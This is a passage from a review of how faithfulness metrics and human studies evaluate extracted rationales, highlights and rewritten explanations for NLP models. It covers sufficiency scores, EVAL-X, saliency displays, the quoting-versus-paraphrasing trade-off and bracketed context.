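A developer would have to build such a program deliberately, so these results don't imply that existing scores are fraudulent. If researchers don't change the model, they can still use the scores to compare two explanation methods on it. But the results show that a higher benchmark score doesn't prove an explanation is better, particularly if developers train their models to raise that score.

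Hsia and colleagues also defeated EVAL-X, a measure that uses a separate evaluator trained on randomly masked texts. The evaluator predicts the correct label from the rationale, which should make it hard for a selector to encode the label in an arbitrary choice of words. They built rationales using only the predicted label and word counts, by picking the words in each review that are most typical of that label. With 10 words per review, the evaluator was right 83.7 per cent of the time, and with 100 words it almost exactly matched the model's accuracy of 92.5 per cent. Readers could probably predict the label from these rationales too, but the selection used no information about how the model reached its answer.

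### Partial deletion

The basic scores treat every word as either in the rationale or out of it, so a word that barely gets in counts as much as the most important one. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (Zhao and Aletras, 2023) proposes soft versions that disturb each word by an amount that depends on its importance. Soft sufficiency keeps important words nearly intact and removes most of the signal from unimportant ones, while soft comprehensiveness does the reverse.

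*Comparing Explanation Faithfulness between Multilingual and Monolingual Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024) describes the soft versions as more robust than the originals. It also divides each score by the score for a random baseline, so a result above 1 is better than chance. This makes the scores easier to interpret than raw ones. However, soft scores are computed on inputs in which a word can be 30 per cent present, and people cannot read such an input.

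The two versions can also lead to different conclusions. *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) evaluated ten hate-speech classifiers that had learned from human rationales, using English posts. The classifier with the worst ordinary sufficiency (0.293) had the best soft sufficiency (0.092). The one with the best ordinary sufficiency (−0.033) had the third-worst soft sufficiency (0.334). The study trained each classifier only once, so some of the reversal may be noise, but a developer relying on one version could easily have picked a classifier that ranks near the bottom on the other.

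### What sufficiency captures, and which annotator to trust

If low sufficiency identifies informative rationales, a model should do especially well on texts whose rationales score low. Kamp and colleagues tested this on six datasets, using human rationales and four small models (at most 160 million parameters), and found the opposite in several cases. In one, they trained BERT to attend to human rationales and tested how well it detected arguments on unfamiliar topics. Its accuracy was 62 percentage points higher on the tenth of texts with the highest sufficiency scores than on the tenth with the lowest.

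They conclude that the score reflects how the surrounding text interacts with the rationale, rather than how informative the rationale is, and suggest calling it "contextual impact". The name fits, but part of the result follows from arithmetic. Their example uses the model's confidence in the correct label. If that confidence is only 0.20 for the full text, the model is wrong and its confidence can't fall by more than 0.20. A fall of 0.80 is possible only if confidence starts at 0.80 or higher. The largest falls would therefore tend to occur on texts the model got right, regardless of which words people had marked.

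The score of a human rationale also depends on who marked it. Muscato and colleagues report agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) of 0.49 among three annotators marking words in English posts, and 0.62 between two experts marking Portuguese comments. Researchers commonly keep only the words that most annotators chose, which hides the disagreement.

Kamp and colleagues combined annotators' marks on the English posts in two ways, keeping either every word that anyone marked or only the words that everyone marked. The more inclusive rationales had better sufficiency for all four models. They are also longer, and a longer rationale will usually preserve more of the model's confidence, so this result doesn't show that the disputed words were especially informative. It does suggest that researchers can improve a human rationale's sufficiency score by changing how they combine the marks.

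### Why the scores can't stand in for a reader

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores can show which of two methods selects words that have more effect on a model's confidence, provided both methods explain the same predictions of the same model with the same number of words, and both score better than randomly chosen words. Comparisons between models are much less reliable because models respond differently to missing text.

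Comprehensibility depends on a snippet's wording and on what the reader knows, and the formulas for sufficiency and comprehensiveness include neither. Kamp and colleagues found that average sufficiency was positive for BERT across their tasks, meaning that BERT lost confidence when given only the human rationales. It was negative overall for ModernBERT, a newer model of similar size, which tended to gain confidence. Both models were given the same rationales, so the scores differed even though the text was equally easy for a person to understand.

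Measuring the loss for a reader requires doing the same subtraction with people's scores instead of the model's. Feng and colleagues found a large loss for readers even though the model's answers stayed the same.

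## Snippets compared with highlights in context and rewritten explanations

Readers should lose less meaning if the display restores some of the context that extraction removed. It can highlight the chosen words in the full text or replace the snippet with new sentences that make sense on their own.

### Highlights inside the full text

When highlights appear in the full text, readers can see a "not" that the selection left out or find what a pronoun refers to, but they still have to infer from the highlighting what mattered to the model. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, tested how well people do this. They showed 50 crowd workers 150 short review sentences, with each word in a shade of red that supposedly reflected its importance to a sentiment classifier. Workers rated how important one word in each sentence had been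 to the model, on a scale from 1 to 7. The shades were random, so they had no connection with a word's length or meaning.

Colour had by far the largest effect on the ratings. Ratings also rose with word length up to about eight letters, probably because a longer word has a larger coloured area, so "terrible" would tend to look more important than "not" in the same shade. Participants gave lower ratings to words in long sentences and higher ratings to words with strong sentiment.

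The effect of sentiment suggests that people's ratings partly reflected what would matter to them. One worker gave a red full stop only a 3 because it was unclear why a full stop would be important. Another, rating "it" in "took care of it", found the word meaningless outside the phrase but concluded from the uncoloured spaces that the model must have treated the word by itself. Readers who see the whole sentence still can't tell whether the marked words counted separately or together.

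Schuff and colleagues repeated the test twice, first with 25 German speakers and a fact-checking task, then with 60 people and importance scores from a real classifier. Word length distorted the ratings in all three studies, while the other effects varied. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023) reports the same effect of length for Wikipedia sentences. Bar charts, which give long and short words the same space, removed the length effect, but most of the other distortions remained.

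These studies used graded shades, so the distortion may be smaller when a display highlights words in a single shade. They also measured how important people thought each word was, not whether people understood the text.

Context can hide a model's mistake. Suppose a display highlights "film" and "good" in "The film is not good". Readers will understand that the review is negative, but they may assume the model took "not" into account. Someone who saw only "film good" would at least know which words the model had selected.

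### Written explanations compared with highlights

*Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* compares highlighted words with written explanations of why a product review was fake or genuine. The 166 participants saw both kinds side by side for six reviews. One written explanation pointed out that the reviewer described buying the product both as a Christmas gift for a daughter and as a birthday gift for a son. Highlighting the words "daughter" and "son" can't state that the two stories conflict.

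Participants strongly preferred the written explanations. Understandability averaged 1.31 on a scale that apparently ran from −2 (highlights much better) to 2 (written explanation much better). But these ratings correlated at 0.99 with ratings of satisfaction, so people seem to have rated the explanations overall instead of judging understandability separately.

The two explanations also came from different models. A trained classifier supplied the highlights, while ChatGPT 5.0 judged the reviews itself and wrote the text. The researchers prompted it to reason like the shoppers they had interviewed, rather than report the classifier's reasons, and asked for a "convincing" explanation. The results therefore show what people like to read, but don't show whether they understood a model better. ChatGPT also labelled all six reviews correctly, so the study can't show whether its explanations would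 have misled people when it was wrong.

### Extracted and rewritten evidence

In *Human Evaluation of Spoken vs. Visual Explanations for Open-Domain QA*, González, Bansal and colleagues (2020) measured decisions instead of preferences. Each of their 525 crowd workers judged 40 answers that a question-answering system had taken from Wikipedia, half of them wrong. Workers earned 15 cents for accepting a correct answer and lost 15 cents for accepting a wrong one, while rejecting an answer did not affect their pay.

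There were seven groups of 75 people. Some received an extracted explanation, either the sentence containing the answer or the whole passage of about 100 tokens. Others heard a sentence the researchers wrote, which was as long as the extracted sentence but included more facts from the passage. Everyone who received an explanation was also told the system's confidence and the title of the Wikipedia article. The times in the table include time spent listening.

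| Given with the answer | Speech: right decisions | Speech: seconds per question | Screen: right decisions | Screen: seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.2% | 10.2 | not tested | not tested |
| Confidence only | 68.1% | 9.4 | not tested | not tested |
| Rewritten sentence | 71.3% | 24.4 | not tested | not tested |
| Extracted sentence | 75.6% | 24.3 | 74.7% | 10.4 |
| Extracted passage | 70.4% | 44.9 | 77.6% | 16.1 |

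In speech, the extracted sentence clearly did better than confidence alone, while the smaller gain from the rewritten sentence could be due to chance. Listeners more often called the rewritten sentence too long, though both took the same time to hear. González and colleagues suspect it contained too much information to take in at once. Readers can reread a dense sentence, so the rewritten sentence might have done better on screen.

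The experiment also tested whether condensing a passage helps, not whether restoring missing context does, because the rewriting was not designed to repair snippets. For example, one extracted sentence was about Netflix, which had "canceled 'Marco Polo' after two seasons". The rewritten version added the show's financial losses but replaced its name with "the show", so listeners had to identify it from the article title.

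More of the original text seemed to help only when people could skim it. In speech, the full passage did worse than the single sentence, and nearly 65 per cent of listeners found it too long. On screen, over 85 per cent of people found the passage the right length, and it did three points better than the sentence, though that difference could be due to chance.

Most of the mistakes had little to do with missing context. González and colleagues attribute 60 to 65 per cent of them to evidence that sounded plausible but didn't answer the question. For example, the system named Saint Anthony of Padua as the patron saint of adoptive parents, but its evidence was only that he was a Portuguese priest and friar. Another 30 to 35 per cent involved words shared by the question and the evidence. Asked how many baseball teams are in the National League, the system answered 30. People accepted this even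 though the evidence was a complete sentence that began "A total of 30 teams play in the National League" but went on to include the American League and give the correct figure of 15 teams for each.

At least 80 per cent of people found the responses helpful in every group given confidence or an explanation, although accuracy in these groups ranged from 68 to 78 per cent. The researchers had removed questions where a correct answer came with irrelevant evidence, so the extracts were probably more useful than they would be in practice.

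### Quoting, paraphrasing and checking

Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024), in *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, compared several degrees of rewriting. Thirty-one annotators judged answers to 480 queries. The most extractive answers were lists of snippets, each about 1,000 characters long. GPT-4 produced four other versions:

- **Quoted:** word-for-word quotes joined by a few added words. On average, 82 per cent of the words were inside quotation marks.
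- **Paraphrased:** the same information in new words.
- **Condensed:** a version that could leave things out and draw conclusions from the quotes.
- **Expanded:** a version that could also add claims.

GPT-4 wrote the last three by reworking the quoted answer, so they all started from the same evidence.

Annotators found the snippet lists the least fluent and the least useful. The quoted answers were much better on both measures, and the rewritten ones were more fluent still. But paraphrasing alone didn't make answers more useful for medical questions or questions that needed several steps of reasoning. One such question was whether the directors of two films came from the same country. The quoted and paraphrased answers contained information about each director and left the comparison to the reader, whereas the condensed answer began with "No". Readers needed the conclusion more than smoother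 wording, as in the example of the dog on the race track.

Annotators took over 40 per cent longer to decide whether the cited sources supported a paraphrased sentence than a quoted one. The number of citations probably explains little of this, since the paraphrased answers averaged 1.33 citations per cited sentence and the quoted answers 1.19. People checking a quote only have to make sure it isn't taken out of context, but for a paraphrase they also have to check that the new words mean the same thing.

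Checking took up to three times as long for another system, in which GPT-4 answered without sources and a search tool then added citations. The citations fully supported only 43.4 per cent of the system's sentences.

Rewriting a quoted snippet can make it more coherent, but it can also add claims the quote doesn't support. Both happen in an answer about the Episcopal Church written for a third-grader. The quoted version opens with "In contrast, the Episcopal Church puts an emphasis on shared authority", but nothing comes before it to contrast with. The paraphrase fixes this by dropping "In contrast". The condensed version is the easiest to read, but it ends with "They work together to make sure everyone agrees" and cites the same quote, even though shared authority doesn't imply that everyone agrees.

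### Whether fluent explanations help people answer

Free-text explanations don't have to stay close to a source. Joshi, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Are Machine Rationales (Not) Useful to Humans?*, tested whether explanations from three language models helped people answer yes-or-no questions from StrategyQA and multiple-choice questions from OBQA. Five people answered each question before and after reading an explanation, and the researchers used the majority answer.

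| Dataset | Wrong before, right after | Wrong after | Right both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | 17.8% | 35.0% | 47.2% |
| OBQA | 15.3% | 54.9% | 29.9% |

Joshi and colleagues call only the explanations in the first column useful, and conclude that their usefulness is far from satisfactory. That standard is strict, because an explanation can't correct an answer that was already right. At most 52.8 per cent of the StrategyQA answers were wrong at first, so people corrected at least a third of their wrong answers after seeing the explanations. For OBQA, the share is at least a fifth. But anyone who changes a wrong answer to a yes-or-no question will be right, whether or not they understood the explanation.

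The table also doesn't show how often explanations misled people, because "wrong after" combines people who were wrong all along with people who changed a correct answer. One explanation that didn't help was about whether the rapper 50 Cent gets along with Jeffrey Atkins. It described Atkins as a good friend who had recorded with 50 Cent, but the correct answer is no. The explanation is grammatical and makes sense on its own, so neither quality guarantees that an explanation is true.

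An explanation can count as useful even when it is wrong. A model was helping people decide whether Al Capone could have read works from the Harlem Renaissance. It wrote that the movement "began in the late 1600's" and that Capone was born in 1888. People corrected their answer to yes, but they learned a date for the movement that was more than two centuries too early.

Joshi and colleagues also had people judge eight properties of the explanations, including grammar and factual accuracy. No single property or pair of properties was enough to predict whether an explanation would help. T5-Large had the highest accuracy on StrategyQA, but people were also wrong most often after reading its explanations, at 44 per cent of them compared with 26 per cent for GPT-3. All three models are long out of date, so these rates are weak evidence about current models.

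Free text can also reveal the answer without explaining it. In *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales*, Sun, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022) showed people human-written explanations and the answer options, but not the questions. People picked the right answer 43 per cent of the time for the CoS-E dataset and 78 per cent for ECQA, compared with the 20 per cent expected from guessing among five options. But 88 per cent of the CoS-E explanations the researchers classified by hand gave no background knowledge. For a question about where to find a cheap book, the whole explanation was "discount shop retail shop".

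### Explanations guided by extracted passages

In *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking*, Sun, Warren and colleagues (2025) tried to base written explanations on the words that mattered to the model. Their system, CLUE, explains why a model is uncertain about a claim after reading two pieces of evidence. It uses the model's attention weights to find related passages in the claim and the evidence, and GPT-4o labels each pair as agreeing, disagreeing or unrelated. CLUE then adds the three highest-scoring pairs to the prompt for the explanation. A second version also reduces the model's attention to all other words while it writes.

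Twelve people ranked three explanations for each of ten claims. Two of the three came from CLUE and one from an ordinary prompt, so random rankings would put a CLUE explanation first 67 per cent of the time. The participants did so 73 per cent of the time for helpfulness, 76 per cent for avoiding redundancy and 68 per cent for overall quality. These results are weaker evidence of a consistent preference for CLUE than the paper suggests.

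The average ranks for overall quality were almost the same, at 1.91 and 1.93 for the two CLUE versions and 1.97 for the ordinary prompt. The participants also rarely agreed with each other. Kendall's W, which is 0 for no agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was below 0.16 in 18 of 20 comparisons. The study is therefore weak evidence that guiding an explanation with extracted passages makes it better for readers.

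The evidence on faithfulness is clearer. The researchers inserted random words into the input and tested whether the explanations were more likely to mention the words that changed the model's uncertainty most. For the model in the reader study, the correlations on the two datasets were −0.03 and −0.08 with the ordinary prompt, and 0.03 and 0.10 with the second version of CLUE, which is better but still close to zero. The explanations also mentioned at most 44 per cent of the passage pairs that the prompt had told the model to discuss.

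Sun and colleagues suggest that the second version follows the extracted passages more closely but reads less naturally because some of those passages are fragments. Their explanation is plausible, but the difference between ranks of 1.91 and 1.93 is too small to support it.

### What a rewrite can hide

If a predictor received only "film good" and output "negative", someone with access to the full review could rewrite the snippet as "The film is not good". Readers would then understand the review and agree with the label, but the strange prediction would look sensible to them because they would wrongly believe that the predictor's input had included the word "not".

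The same problem can arise when a rewrite only restores a name. If a predictor's input was "It is published by Sun Media", changing "It" to "The Ottawa Sun" gives readers information that the predictor may not have had. Rewriting can also introduce errors, as when the program that Jolly and colleagues used described hikers as suspects.

Rewriting the snippet before the prediction avoids this problem, because the reader and the predictor then get the same words. But the rewriting program has access to the full text and could put its own conclusion into the snippet, leaving the predictor only to repeat it.

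This matters less to people who read snippets only to save time, since they can check a rewrite against the document. But for someone who wants to know why a model made a mistake, even an accurate rewrite may hide the words the model used.

### Keeping the original words visible

Showing the source beside the rewrite lets readers check the rewrite, but they may not. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, 2026), people judged claims and an AI system's verdicts on them, and could open the underlying evidence. They relied on the evidence in all conditions, but used it less when they also had a written explanation. They did turn to it when the explanation seemed insufficient or flawed. This protects them only from errors they can notice, and nothing in the sentence about everyone in the Episcopal Church agreeing would prompt a reader to check it.

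A more cautious approach is to keep the snippet word for word and add only the missing context, in brackets. "It [the Ottawa Sun] is published by Sun Media" identifies the newspaper and shows that its name was not in the model's selection. In the running example, "film [is not] good" shows both that the review is negative and that the model left out the "not". Many of the small edits that Choi and colleagues' annotators made to Wikipedia sentences could be made this way.

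The quoted answers in the study by Worledge and colleagues resemble snippets with bracketed context, because quotation marks separate the source's words from the added ones. Annotators found these answers more fluent and useful than plain snippets, and faster to check than any of the rewritten versions. But the added words mainly joined quotes and didn't supply missing names, and the quoted answers left out much of the irrelevant text in the snippets. A direct test of brackets would show people the same snippet alone, with bracketed context, and fully rewritten, then ask them what the text means and which words the model selected.
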